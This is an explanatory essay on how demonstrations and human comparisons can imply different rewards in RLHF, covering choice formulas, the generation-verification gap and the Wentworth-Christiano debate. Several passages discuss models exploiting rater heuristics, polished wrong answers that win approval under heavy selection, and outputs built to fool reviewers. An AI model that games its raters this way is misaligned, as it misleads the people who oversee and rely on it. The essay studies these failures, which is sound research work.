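# Judging versus producing: why demonstrations and human comparisons can imply different rewards for language models

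## Two ways of teaching a language model what people want

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it from the internet, and a model with no other training often answers questions badly. Developers therefore train it further on data that people supply for this purpose, much of which consists of demonstrations and comparisons. In a demonstration, a person (the demonstrator) writes an output as an example of what the model should do. In a comparison, a person (the rater) reads two or more outputs, usually the model's own, and picks the best. Developers can use either kind of data to infer a reward, which is a score for each possible output that reflects how much people want it. The two kinds of data sometimes lead to different rewards, though ideally they would lead to the same one.

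A medical question from 2022 shows how demonstrations and comparisons can favor different answers. Someone who had run into a metal bar asked a Reddit forum whether to see a doctor about a lump on the head, a headache and a sore neck. A physician replied with only a list of eight warning signs and told them to rush to the emergency room if any developed in the next 24 hours. Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) put the same question to ChatGPT in *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. The chatbot wrote several paragraphs that urged caution, described the symptoms of concussion, listed eight warning signs of its own, recommended a doctor's visit for neck pain and advised rest. Three licensed health professionals read both answers without knowing who had written which, and all three preferred the chatbot's. They scored the physician's answer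 slightly higher for the quality of its information (4.67 to 4.33 out of 5) but the chatbot's much higher for empathy (4.67 to 2.33).

A developer would infer that a good answer is short and limited to the danger signs if they used the physician's reply as a demonstration, but long, explanatory and concerned in tone if they used the raters' verdict as a comparison.

The difference may arise because people can recognise better work than they can produce. A volunteer on a forum may lack the time or skill to write a fuller answer that a colleague would recognise as better. In that case the comparison carries information that the demonstration lacks. Alternatively, the length and warmth of the chatbot's answer may have swayed the raters, while a careful demonstrator left those things out because they do not help anyone decide whether to go to hospital. The scores are not enough to determine which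 explanation is right. The physician's lead on information is only one point in total across three raters, and a frightened patient may have good reason to want some sympathy.

### Learning from demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects prompts, has demonstrators write answers to them, and adjusts the model to make those answers more probable. The model learns to produce text like the examples, without any ranking of one answer above another. In *Llama 2*, the report on Meta's openly released model, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe stopping at 27,540 examples. They had found that a few thousand careful examples from their own contractors improved the model more than millions from outside datasets.

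Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) point out in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* that fine-tuning reproduces an expert's outputs but doesn't recover an explicit reward that anyone could inspect or train against. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover one. It assumes that the demonstrator was roughly pursuing some reward, and it searches for a reward under which the demonstrator's outputs score higher than the alternatives.

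Wiliński and colleagues tried this with 4,000 demonstrations written by another language model, GPT-5.1, instead of human experts. They described each answer by eight features, including its length and its scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, and fitted a simple classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from answers by the model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-3B. The more like a demonstration the classifier scored an answer, the higher its reward. After fine-tuning alone, the trained model beat its original version in 79.0% of the comparisons that an AI judge decided. After further training on the inferred reward, it won 85.8%. So demonstrations can contain information about a reward that imitation alone doesn't use, at least when a stronger model writes them. Few developers try to recover this information. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a current course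 on training with human feedback, Lambert calls inverse reinforcement learning oddly absent from practice.

### Learning from comparisons

The usual way of learning from comparisons comes from work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which they preferred. A neural network learned to predict these choices by scoring each clip, while the agent learned to behave in ways that scored higher. About an hour of human judgements was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

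The network that gives the scores is called a reward model, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For a language model it usually has three steps. First, the developer fine-tunes the model on demonstrations so that its outputs are worth comparing. Then raters compare outputs, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-2 and added a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. A reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those raters have judged, and without the penalty, training can push the language model toward outputs unlike them.

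For Llama 2, annotators wrote a prompt, read two answers from different variants of the model, chose one and marked how strongly they preferred it. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons, about fifty for every demonstration. The imbalance was partly deliberate. Touvron and colleagues checked 180 examples by hand, found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often competitive with those the annotators had written, and so put more of the annotators' time into comparisons.

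The order of training matters when the two kinds of data disagree. The model is trained on demonstrations first and comparisons second, and *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) warns that the second stage may erase, or never use, information found only in the demonstrations. Developers also rarely work out the reward that their demonstrations imply, so they have nothing to check the reward model against and can miss a disagreement.

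### Two formulas for how people choose

To infer a reward from human behaviour, a developer needs an assumption about how the reward leads to the behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one assumption covers both demonstrations and comparisons, namely that the person chooses from a set of options and tends to choose those with a high reward.

For a demonstration, the probability that a person answers a given prompt by writing y is

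P(y) = exp(β·r(y)) / Σ exp(β·r(y′)), with the sum over every y′ in C.

Here r(y) is the reward of the output y. C is the choice set, the outputs the person could have written, and y′ stands for each of them in turn. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets, which makes every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. β, which is zero or larger, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose C holds three possible answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The person writes the best answer about 67% of the time at β = 1 and about 95% of the time at β = 3. At β = 0 each answer is equally likely, so a demonstration gives no information about the reward.

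For comparisons, the standard formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two outputs the rater compares, r is the reward, and σ turns the difference between their rewards, z, into a probability. If the rewards are equal, the rater is equally likely to pick either output. If one reward is higher by 1, the rater has a 73% chance of picking that output, and if it is higher by 2, an 88% chance. The choice is never certain, however large the difference. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, derives the formula by assuming that the rater perceives each output's true reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution,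 which has a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

If the choice set C contains only y₁ and y₂, and β is 1, the first formula becomes the second. On this account, a demonstration differs from a comparison in its set of options. A rater's options are shown on the screen, but the developer has to guess a demonstrator's options, usually by assuming that the person could have written anything. An advantage of this assumption is that one demonstration counts as evidence against a huge number of alternatives, whereas one comparison counts against a single alternative. But Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about the choice set can lead to a wrong reward, and Zeng and colleagues also list the need to know the full choice set as a limitation of the demonstration formula.

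The developer fits r the same way in both cases. For any candidate r, the formula gives the probability of each demonstration or comparison in the data, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the dataset. The developer looks for the r that maximizes this likelihood.

### When the two rewards conflict

Two learned rewards can assign different numbers and still be equivalent. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes neither formula's result, because only differences between answers count. Doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change the demonstration formula's result either. Both formulas also allow for mistakes, so a few demonstrations that raters would have voted down are to be expected.

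Demonstrations and comparisons imply conflicting rewards when no single r fits both datasets well. In a simplified version of the head-injury example, with invented numbers, there are only two possible answers, one short and one long. Nine out of ten demonstrators write the short answer, and nine out of ten raters pick the long one. With β at 1, the demonstrations fit best if the short answer's reward is about 2.2 higher, and the comparisons fit best if the long answer's reward is higher by the same amount. The best compromise gives both answers equal reward, which makes each dataset about forty times less probable than it is under the reward that fits it best. More data with the same splits would make the misfit worse. Changing β doesn't help, because a larger β strengthens the demonstrators' predicted preference for the higher-reward answer and a smaller one weakens it, but no value reverses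 it.

Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, explain what happens when a learner combines such conflicting sources in the standard way, by multiplying their likelihoods. Every candidate reward makes at least one source very improbable, so all the products are tiny, and the candidate with the largest one probably has it for no good reason. They attribute the problem to misspecification, a false assumption in the learner's model of how people produce the data. In their example, Alice says she wants avocado toast but nearly always eats cake. She may mention toast to impress her friends, in which case it is a mistake to take her words literally. Or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation, in which case it is a mistake to infer her wishes from her behaviour. At least one of the two methods gives a confident wrong answer,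 and the learner cannot tell which from the conflict alone.

In each of the rival explanations of the head-injury case, one formula misdescribes how people choose. If people recognise better work than they can produce, the demonstration formula is wrong, because the long answer was never really among the physician's options and the failure to write it is weak evidence about its reward. If length and warmth sway raters, the comparison formula is wrong, because the raters' choices reflect the reward plus a bonus for qualities that have no value in themselves. Both explanations could be true, or neither may be, and demonstrators and raters may be different people who want different things.

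### Where the two explanations come from

Learning from comparisons was proposed partly because people can judge behaviour they cannot produce. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method for tasks where a person can only "recognize" the right behaviour, such as steering a robot with many joints and a very non-human body. Inverse reinforcement learning is little use there because it needs demonstrations, which nobody can supply.

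A year later, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a research plan from the AI company DeepMind, made the idea an explicit assumption that for many tasks “evaluation of outcomes is easier than producing the correct behavior”. This is the generation–evaluation asymmetry. By “easier”, Leike and colleagues meant needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights, and they noted a possible parallel with computational complexity theory. If the assumption holds, people can train a system to do tasks that they could not do themselves, whereas a system that learns from demonstrations needs someone who already knows roughly how to do the task, and will seldom become far better than people. Leike and colleagues did not think the assumption holds everywhere. Judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as giving one, although they expected judging to be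 easier than answering when the user also asks for an explanation.

Touvron and colleagues applied the argument to chatbots in 2023, in a passage headed “Beyond Human Supervision”. Many of the team had begun the project preferring demonstrations. They came to think that a model that learns from demonstrations can't write better than the best annotators, but that people can still usefully compare two answers that are both better than anything they could write. They compared this to art, which people can appreciate and criticise without being accomplished artists. They also noted that annotators write very differently from one another, some of them badly, and that a fine-tuned model learns from the bad examples as well as the good. Annotators probably differ less when they compare answers, which would favour comparisons even if judging were no easier than writing. Touvron and colleagues drew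 these lessons from building one model, and they offered their largest claim, that RLHF is what lets models write better than people, as a conjecture.

These papers are old for the field, but their reasoning is still used. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook with material from 2026, Lambert says a core intuition for why preference data works so well is that both people and AI models find it “far easier” to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

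The opposing view is nearly as old. Ziegler and colleagues, including Paul Christiano and two others who worked on the 2017 paper, trained GPT-2 to summarise articles, and the model mostly copied out whole sentences. Raters liked the results, but the team suspected that some raters were treating copied text as a quick sign of accuracy, and wrote that the model might be exploiting the fact that “labelers rely on simple heuristics”. They added that having the same pool of raters evaluate the finished model could not settle the question, because it would show only that training had succeeded in pleasing them.

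The general claim is that raters reward surface cues, such as length, a confident tone or neat formatting, which can win approval without making an output better. Lambert, who calls judging far easier than writing, also accepts much of this. In the same chapter, Lambert warns that preference data is prone to subtle biases, including biases toward long answers, certain kinds of formatting, strong opening lines, and answers that flatter the reader or agree with them. Lambert considers the length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than the others.

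## Why judging can be easier than producing, and when it is not

The idea that people judge better than they produce comes from several different experiences. A teacher checks a proof faster than a student finds it, a witness picks a name from a list after failing to recall it, and readers admire novels that they couldn't have written. Language model researchers use one term, the generation–verification gap, for all of these cases, in which a person or a model is better at checking answers than at giving them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that the term covers at least three phenomena, which they call computational, factual and aesthetic gaps. Evidence for one may be only weak evidence for the others.

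### Computational, factual and aesthetic gaps

A computational gap exists when checking a solution takes less work than finding one. Jason Wei, an AI researcher, gives the example of Sudoku in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. A solver may have to try many candidates, but anyone can check a finished grid against the rules. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024), a post on John D. Cook's mathematics blog, gives an example with a much larger gap, in which one person multiplies two 1,000-digit primes and asks another to recover them from the product. A computer can check a proposed pair in a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible.

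For factual questions, the gap between judging and producing is the difference between recognition and recall, which psychologists have studied for decades. Davidson and colleagues suggest that this gap is larger in language models because the two tasks differ in form. To check whether Paris is the capital of France, a model only has to choose between true and false. To name the capital, it has to pick the right word out of its whole vocabulary, and a longer answer adds a chance of error with every word. They also point out that the difficulty of checking depends on the wrong answers presented, since "Banana" is easier to reject than "London". Likewise, how often a rater picks the better of two outputs must depend on what the other output is.

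An aesthetic gap exists when someone can appreciate work that they could not make. People can see that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant without being able to explain why, let alone write like him. Davidson and colleagues add that language models can also prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them. They warn that aesthetic quality is hard to measure objectively, whereas a factual claim or a solution is right or wrong.

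The case for comparisons rests mostly on the aesthetic gap. A developer can often check a stated fact or a solved equation by looking up the answer or running a test, and has little need for a rater's preference. Comparisons are most useful for advice, explanations and summaries, where nobody has written down what makes one good. Touvron and colleagues used an aesthetic analogy, art criticism, when they defended comparisons for Llama 2. In the head-injury case, a rater relies on factual recognition to confirm that a listed symptom is a real danger sign, but whether length and warmth made the chatbot's answer better is closer to a question of taste.

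The argument depends most on the gap between judging and producing in matters of taste, where the gap is also hardest to demonstrate. With facts and equations, a researcher can count how often raters are right. Taste has no separate answer key, so a rater who recognises good explanations and a rater who simply likes long ones may make the same choices.

### The analogy with P versus NP

In 2018, Leike and colleagues mentioned a possible parallel with complexity theory that people who write about AI still often use. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes. The problem of whether a large Sudoku has a solution is in NP, because a correctly filled grid proves that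 it does. Everything in P is also in NP, because a computer that can solve a problem quickly can check the answer without being given a proof.

Most computer scientists believe that NP contains problems outside P, so that finding a solution is sometimes much harder than checking one, but no one has published a proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed the question as unsolved on 28 November 2026. On the same day, Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (2026) reported rumours that it had been solved. Davidson and colleagues therefore overstate what is known when they trace the computational gap to P versus NP and call finding “provably harder” than checking for many problems.

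That month, according to 新智元's Chinese news article *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, within four hours of each other. Anthropic's proof came with 73,000 lines for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. But Lean cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians had in mind. Even when a program checks the proof, a person has to read the statement and judge whether it matches.

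John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), attacks the analogy most directly in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a short post from December 2022. Wentworth argues that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture supports only the claim that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy, which is “rather a less impressive claim”. Wentworth also gives an example in which checking is harder. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter adds a more ordinary example. It is easy to multiply two primes to make a number with exactly two prime factors, but hard to confirm that someone else's large number has this property.

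Both examples are weaker if the checker can ask for evidence. Checking is easy if the producer supplies the two primes along with their product. NP works this way, since the checker gets a proof as well as an answer. Christiano made the practical version of this point in a comment replying to Wentworth. If you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. Similarly, a customer can send back any program that doesn't obviously stop.

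Evidence helps less when the buyer wants to know that something is absent. One bug proves that a program is faulty, but there may be no short proof that a program has no bugs. Another commenter on Wentworth's post noted that asking whether a plan contains no hidden message doesn't have the form of an NP problem, because seeing the plan doesn't make the answer easy to confirm. Many judgements of quality also depend partly on confirming that something is absent. *LLM verification* (2025), a note on Tom Cunningham's website, says it is hard to check whether an academic paper is good, whether a human-written proof is sound or whether code meets its specification, but easy to check whether code passes a particular test. Wei, by contrast, uses the code behind Instagram as an example of easy checking, because engineers need years to write it and users can quickly tell whether the site works. These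 examples concern different properties of software. A user can see that a page loads, but not that the code behind it stores passwords safely, so comparisons by users would teach a model much more about whether a site works than about whether it is secure.

### How much selection can add

Some simple arithmetic shows what comparisons need in order to improve a model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p. It gives two independent answers, and a rater keeps one. If both are right, the rater keeps a right answer, and if both are wrong, a wrong one. The rater's skill matters only for a mixed pair, with one right answer and one wrong, which comes up with probability 2p(1 − p). If the rater picks the right answer of a mixed pair with probability a, then

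P(the kept answer is right) = p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

The second column of the table gives the result for a model that starts at p = 0.3. For the third column, the developer trains the model until it is right as often as the kept answers were, then repeats the whole process twice more with equally accurate raters.

| Rater's accuracy on mixed pairs (a) | Right after one selection | Right after three rounds |
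|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.426 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.258 | 0.19 |

One selection changes p by p(1 − p)(2a − 1). This is positive only if a is above one half, so raters who do worse than chance make the model worse, and repeating the process makes it worse still. The change is also small when p is close to zero. With p = 0.01 and a = 0.8, selection raises p only to about 0.016, because there is rarely a right answer to pick.

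A model that imitates demonstrators who are right 30% of the time will start out right about 30% of the time. Training on human comparisons can then make it better than its demonstrators, but only if it sometimes produces better outputs than they typically do and raters pick those outputs more often than chance.

Raters don't need a special talent for judging to meet this condition. Suppose a rater can evaluate answers only by solving the problem alone, and solves it correctly with probability q. When the rater's own answer is right, it matches the right answer in a mixed pair. When it is wrong, suppose it matches neither answer and the rater guesses. The rater then picks the right answer with probability a = q + (1 − q)/2, which is 0.65 for q = 0.3. A rater who is no better at the task than the model can still raise the model's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.363.

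The result changes if people and models make the same mistakes, because a rater whose own wrong answer matches the model's will confidently pick it. With q = 0.3, a falls below one half once this happens in more than about 43% of the mixed pairs where the rater would have answered the question wrongly alone. Yes-or-no questions are the extreme case. A mixed pair then consists of one "yes" and one "no", so picking between them is the same as answering the question, and a equals q. This is why Leike and colleagues made an exception for yes-or-no answers.

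Selection can improve a model trained on comparisons even if people judge no better than they write, so the improvement is not good evidence that they judge better. A gap between the two abilities does matter for how far the model can improve, because a rater who could never have written the best answers has to recognise them without comparing them with an answer of their own.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a way of writing

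RLHF uses raters' choices to train a reward model, then uses the reward model to train the language model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular alternative, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to raise the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, ask why it should help to train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the language model on its scores, rather than train the language model directly on the comparisons. The reward model learns only from the comparisons, and scoring new answers with it adds no new human judgements. By the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but never add any. Yet studies have repeatedly found that two-stage training does better than direct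 training.

Swamy and colleagues begin by proving that under ideal conditions the detour makes no difference. Any language model π defines a reward for each answer y to a prompt, namely the logarithm of the probability that π gives to y:

r(y) = log π(y).

Direct training puts this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and looks for the model, π*, that makes the raters' choices most probable. Suppose the reward model can represent every reward that comes from a language model in this way, and no others. The reward that best fits the comparisons is then log π*(y). In the second stage of RLHF, the developer looks for the model that maximises expected reward plus entropy, a bonus for keeping answers varied. The solution gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(y)), which is the demonstration formula with β = 1 and every possible answer in the choice set. Since exp(log π*(y)) is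 π*(y), the second stage returns the same maximum-likelihood model as direct training. The proof assumes that both stages find the exact optimum, but it holds for any number of comparisons. A similar theorem covers training with a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

Swamy and colleagues then tried to match these conditions in an experiment. They trained language models from the small, open Pythia family to summarise Reddit posts. The reward model and the language model started from the same fine-tuned model and learned from the same comparisons, and both kinds of training used DPO. In the two-stage version, the language model wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version still won. It also improved a language model already trained directly on the same human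 data.

Further tests gave evidence against several explanations for the advantage. Nearly tripling the number of posts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples simply made the training problem easier to solve. The advantage also remained when all the summaries came from a single model, so it wasn't just that reward models were better at using varied data. Reward models did predict held-out preferences more accurately than language models trained for the same purpose, but both had learned from the same data, so the difference in accuracy still needs explaining.

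Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that a good reward is often simpler than a good way of writing. They give the example of a maze. A learner can recognise a good route by checking that it reaches the goal without going through a wall, but to produce one it has to know which way to turn in every cell. Similarly, a language model has to know at each word which continuations will turn out well, while a reward model scores the finished text. Neural networks often need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a few thousand comparisons might be enough to find roughly the right reward but too few to find the best way of writing directly. The second stage then only has to search among language models that are optimal for some simple reward.

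If this is right, the advantage should vanish on tasks where the reward is as complicated as the writing. Swamy and colleagues built two such tasks. In one, the summaries were only two words long, so there was almost nothing to plan, and two-stage training gained at most about one percentage point. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a summary written by a person. To learn this score, a reward model must in effect memorise the human summaries, and a model that has memorised them can write them out. Two-stage training gained nothing on this task, but an extra round of direct training raised the score a little, so the model still had room to improve. The two-word task has no such check, and very short summaries may leave little for any method to improve.

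Two other results are less decisive. A much smaller reward model picked summaries about as well as one the size of the language model, which is expected if judging summaries is simple. The advantage also stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as the amount of preference data changed. The hypothesis implies that the advantage should eventually disappear, because with unlimited comparisons direct training would have all the information it needs. Swamy and colleagues plausibly infer that the dataset is far too small for this to happen, but the prediction remains untested. They present their hypothesis only as the explanation with the least evidence against it, and nearly all their own evidence comes from one task and one family of models.

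The experiments test what a computer can learn from preference data, not whether people judge better than they write. Both training methods used comparisons, nobody wrote demonstrations as an alternative, and in several tests GPT-4o replaced the human raters. The argument also doesn't show that comparisons have a special advantage. It resembles the classical case for inverse reinforcement learning and is consistent with the gains Wiliński and colleagues got from demonstrations.

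A simple reward can also be wrong. If raters tend to prefer long answers, a reward model should need very few comparisons to learn "longer is better", which is about as simple as a reward can be. A bias toward simple functions helps a reward model learn what people want, but it could also lead the model to learn their bad habits first.

### Wentworth and Christiano on flaws that are hard to notice

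Wentworth and Christiano have had the sharpest argument about when judging is easier. Their main concern was whether people could give AI systems alignment research, a harder task than answering a chatbot's users, and check the results. In 2022 Jan Leike proposed something like this in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Wentworth objected in the comments that a system trained to write proposals that look promising to a reviewer will also learn to write proposals that fool the reviewer. “Evaluation is not actually easier than generation, when Goodhart is the main problem”, Wentworth wrote, referring to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people optimise for it.

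Christiano replied that this depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science there are “massive gaps” between recognising good work and producing it, even without a formal statement of what to prove. In fields that rest on complicated judgements, recognising good work may not be much easier than producing it. Christiano put alignment research somewhere in the middle.

Wentworth agreed that fields differ, but thought this was clearly because checking is easy where people have already found a precise and robust definition of what they care about, and alignment has few such definitions. Christiano answered that it is also easier to recognise a good definition than to invent one, and that Wentworth was confusing the claim that recognition is difficult with the claim that it is no easier than production.

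In a second part of the argument, Wentworth considered every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good proposals to a reviewer, but only a tiny fraction of those would also be good, because each additional requirement shrinks the set enormously. Christiano pointed out that the same counting argument applies to documents written by people. It would imply that when people try to write something that looks like good alignment work, the result is almost always persuasive but bad, which Christiano called “kind of true and kind of not true”. The conclusion is also the same however skilled the reviewer is, which Christiano took as a sign that the argument misses what matters. Wentworth replied that human authors can examine their own reasoning as well as the finished document.

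Christiano conceded that in a short evaluation, fooling the reviewer is “obviously easier” than doing good work. Doing good work becomes the easier option only when the evaluation is long and includes well-informed critics who look for flaws. This matters for RLHF because an ordinary comparison of two chatbot answers is a short evaluation.

Leike also conceded that the strong version of the claim, that people can tell good proposals from bad ones so reliably that they never accept a bad one, is probably false. If it were true, Leike wrote, RLHF should be enough in principle. Leike was more optimistic that, with AI assistance, people can judge proposals better than they can write them. Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains how the assistance would work with code. A person may miss a subtle bug in a large program, but if a second model points to a suspicious line, the person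 can much more easily decide whether it is a bug. Christiano made the same argument to Wentworth about security flaws. This approach handles hidden flaws well as long as the second model finds them, but when it finds none, the person still doesn't know whether any exist.

Wentworth doubted that experience could settle how common such flaws are. If people can't recognise a kind of flaw, they won't notice many examples of it, however many exist. Christiano suggested looking at cases where the truth becomes known later. In software, for example, someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can prove it by breaking in. He had also looked at entries in a contest for code with concealed malicious behaviour, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once someone had pointed them out. Raters in ordinary comparisons usually have nobody to point out flaws.

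Wentworth returned to the subject in June 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, arguing that most things in Wentworth's home, if researched thoroughly, would turn out to have serious faults that buyers don't notice. Manufacturers have no reason to fix these faults because they don't affect what people buy. In the comments, Wentworth claimed that most real-world problems lie outside NP, using a refrigerator as an example. Nobody can write down a test that only the best refrigerator for Wentworth's long-term values would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a refrigerator is the best wouldn't help, because Wentworth couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values.

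One commenter objected that this stretches complexity theory too far. Complexity classes apply to precisely stated computational problems, and “choose the best refrigerator” isn't one, because nobody has written down a criterion for “best.” More computing power wouldn't help with that. If someone wrote a function that quickly scored each refrigerator correctly, the problem would be easy, since a computer could score them all and pick the highest.

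The objection is sound. Without a written criterion, P versus NP can't show whether judging an essay is easier or harder than writing one. A reward model is an attempt to supply the missing function. Once a developer has one, choosing the highest-scoring answer is trivial, and the only difficulty is whether the scores are right.

The refrigerator example is also consistent with the claim that judging is easier than producing. Someone who overlooks poor insulation can still tell that the food stays cold, and could not have built the refrigerator. But RLHF depends on a different condition, that raters pick the better of two outputs more often than not. A fault that raters never notice doesn't affect their choices, so comparisons don't help remove it. If hiding the fault also makes an output more attractive, comparisons will encourage hiding it.

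Selecting answers by human judgment can go badly wrong even when raters are right most of the time. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right, 60% are plainly wrong, and 10% are wrong but so polished that raters prefer them to right answers. Raters always prefer right answers to plainly wrong ones. When one answer is right and the other wrong, they choose correctly six times out of seven, and keeping whichever of two answers they prefer raises the share of right ones from 30% to 45%. Keeping the answer they like most out of N (best-of-N) gives a right answer with probability 0.9ᴺ − 0.6ᴺ. This is about 53% at N = 4 but only 19% at N = 16, because a large batch nearly always contains a polished wrong answer. Training a model hard against a reward model can have a similar effect. Christiano can therefore be right about the typical pair of outputs even if Wentworth is right about the outputs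 that heavy optimisation selects.

Heavy selection on approval favours errors that raters miss, and demonstrations are less exposed to this problem. Several people made a version of this point in the discussion of Leike's post, arguing that human proposals may contain honest mistakes but are unlikely to result from a search for whatever looks best to a reviewer, and that a system that only imitates them has no incentive to start such a search. A demonstrator's errors can still mislead a model, but they are mostly errors the demonstrator tried and failed to avoid.

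## What a learner infers when demonstrations and comparisons disagree

An example with three invented answers to one question shows what goes wrong when a developer fits a single reward to conflicting demonstrations and comparisons. Each answer has some quality, which people want, and some polish, which has no value in itself.

| Answer | Quality | Polish | Quality plus polish |
|---|---|---|---|
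| A | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The demonstrator cares only about quality but doesn't know enough to write C. The raters can see that C is the best answer, but they also like polish, so they score each answer by the total in the last column. Both explanations for the disagreement therefore apply.

With β at 1, the two choice formulas convert these scores into frequencies. The demonstrator writes A 73% of the time and B 27%, because A's quality is 1 higher than B's. Raters prefer B to A 73% of the time, because B's total is 1 higher than A's. They prefer C to A 88% of the time.

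Suppose the learner, the program that infers the reward, gets 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons of A with B. If it knows that A and B were the demonstrator's only options, each demonstration counts as a vote for one over the other. A gets 73 votes from the demonstrations and 27 from the comparisons, while B gets 27 and 73. Each has 100 votes in total, so the reward function that best fits the pooled data gives A and B equal rewards.

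The developer could trust the demonstrations more and give them three quarters of the weight. A's share of the weighted votes is then 0.75 × 0.731 + 0.25 × 0.269, or about 62%. Under both formulas, the difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds, which here is 0.47, less than half of A's true lead of 1. The learner could recover the full lead only by ignoring the comparisons, but it would then have no information about C, which the demonstrator never wrote.

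In practice, comparisons usually get more weight than demonstrations. If a learner pooled A-versus-B data in Llama 2's ratio of about fifty comparisons to each demonstration and counted every item equally, B would lead by 0.95, almost as much as if there were no demonstrations.

### Answers the demonstrator could not have written

So far, the learner knew that the demonstrator could write only A or B. Suppose the learner instead makes the usual assumption that a demonstrator could have written anything, including C. Then a demonstrator who cares about quality should write C about two thirds of the time, and the chance of seeing ten demonstrations without C is less than 1 in 50,000. The learner therefore treats C's absence as strong evidence that C is bad.

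If the learner knows that the rewards of A and B are 2 and 1, and must decide whether the reward of C is 3 (the truth) or 0, each demonstration of A or B multiplies the odds in favour of 0 by e, about 2.7. After ten demonstrations those odds have grown by a factor of about 22,000, although the demonstrator has never had a chance to write C or reject it.

Comparisons only partly correct this. Suppose 100 comparisons of C with A are added to the earlier 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons of B with A. A learner with the right choice set rates A and B equally and C 2 higher than both. A learner that wrongly thinks C was available to the demonstrator rates C only 0.20 higher than A and B 0.40 higher than A, so it ranks B, the worst of the three answers, first. Another 100 comparisons, of C with B, would return C to first place, but B would still rank above A.

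Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) named this kind of error in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper bag with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both bags will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

Freedman and colleagues then measured how much such errors matter in small simulated grids with patches of lava. A simulated person showed a robot the best route they could think of across a grid, and the robot inferred a reward from the route and acted on it. The researchers compared this robot's performance with that of a robot that knew which routes the person had actually considered.

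In the case of answer C, the learner's assumed choice set contains all the person's real options plus a better one. In 24 trials of this kind, the median loss from the error was zero, but the mean was 0.23 units of reward and the largest was 1.64. When the person's real options already included the best one, assuming extra options made almost no difference on average. This makes sense because a learner who wrongly believes that someone rejected a bad option is still right to conclude that it is bad.

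The losses were far larger when the assumed set contained a better option and left out some of the person's real ones, with the mean rising to 2.06 and the maximum to 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the assumed set, in which case the learner infers the opposite of what the person wants. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest it's safer to assume too many options than too few.

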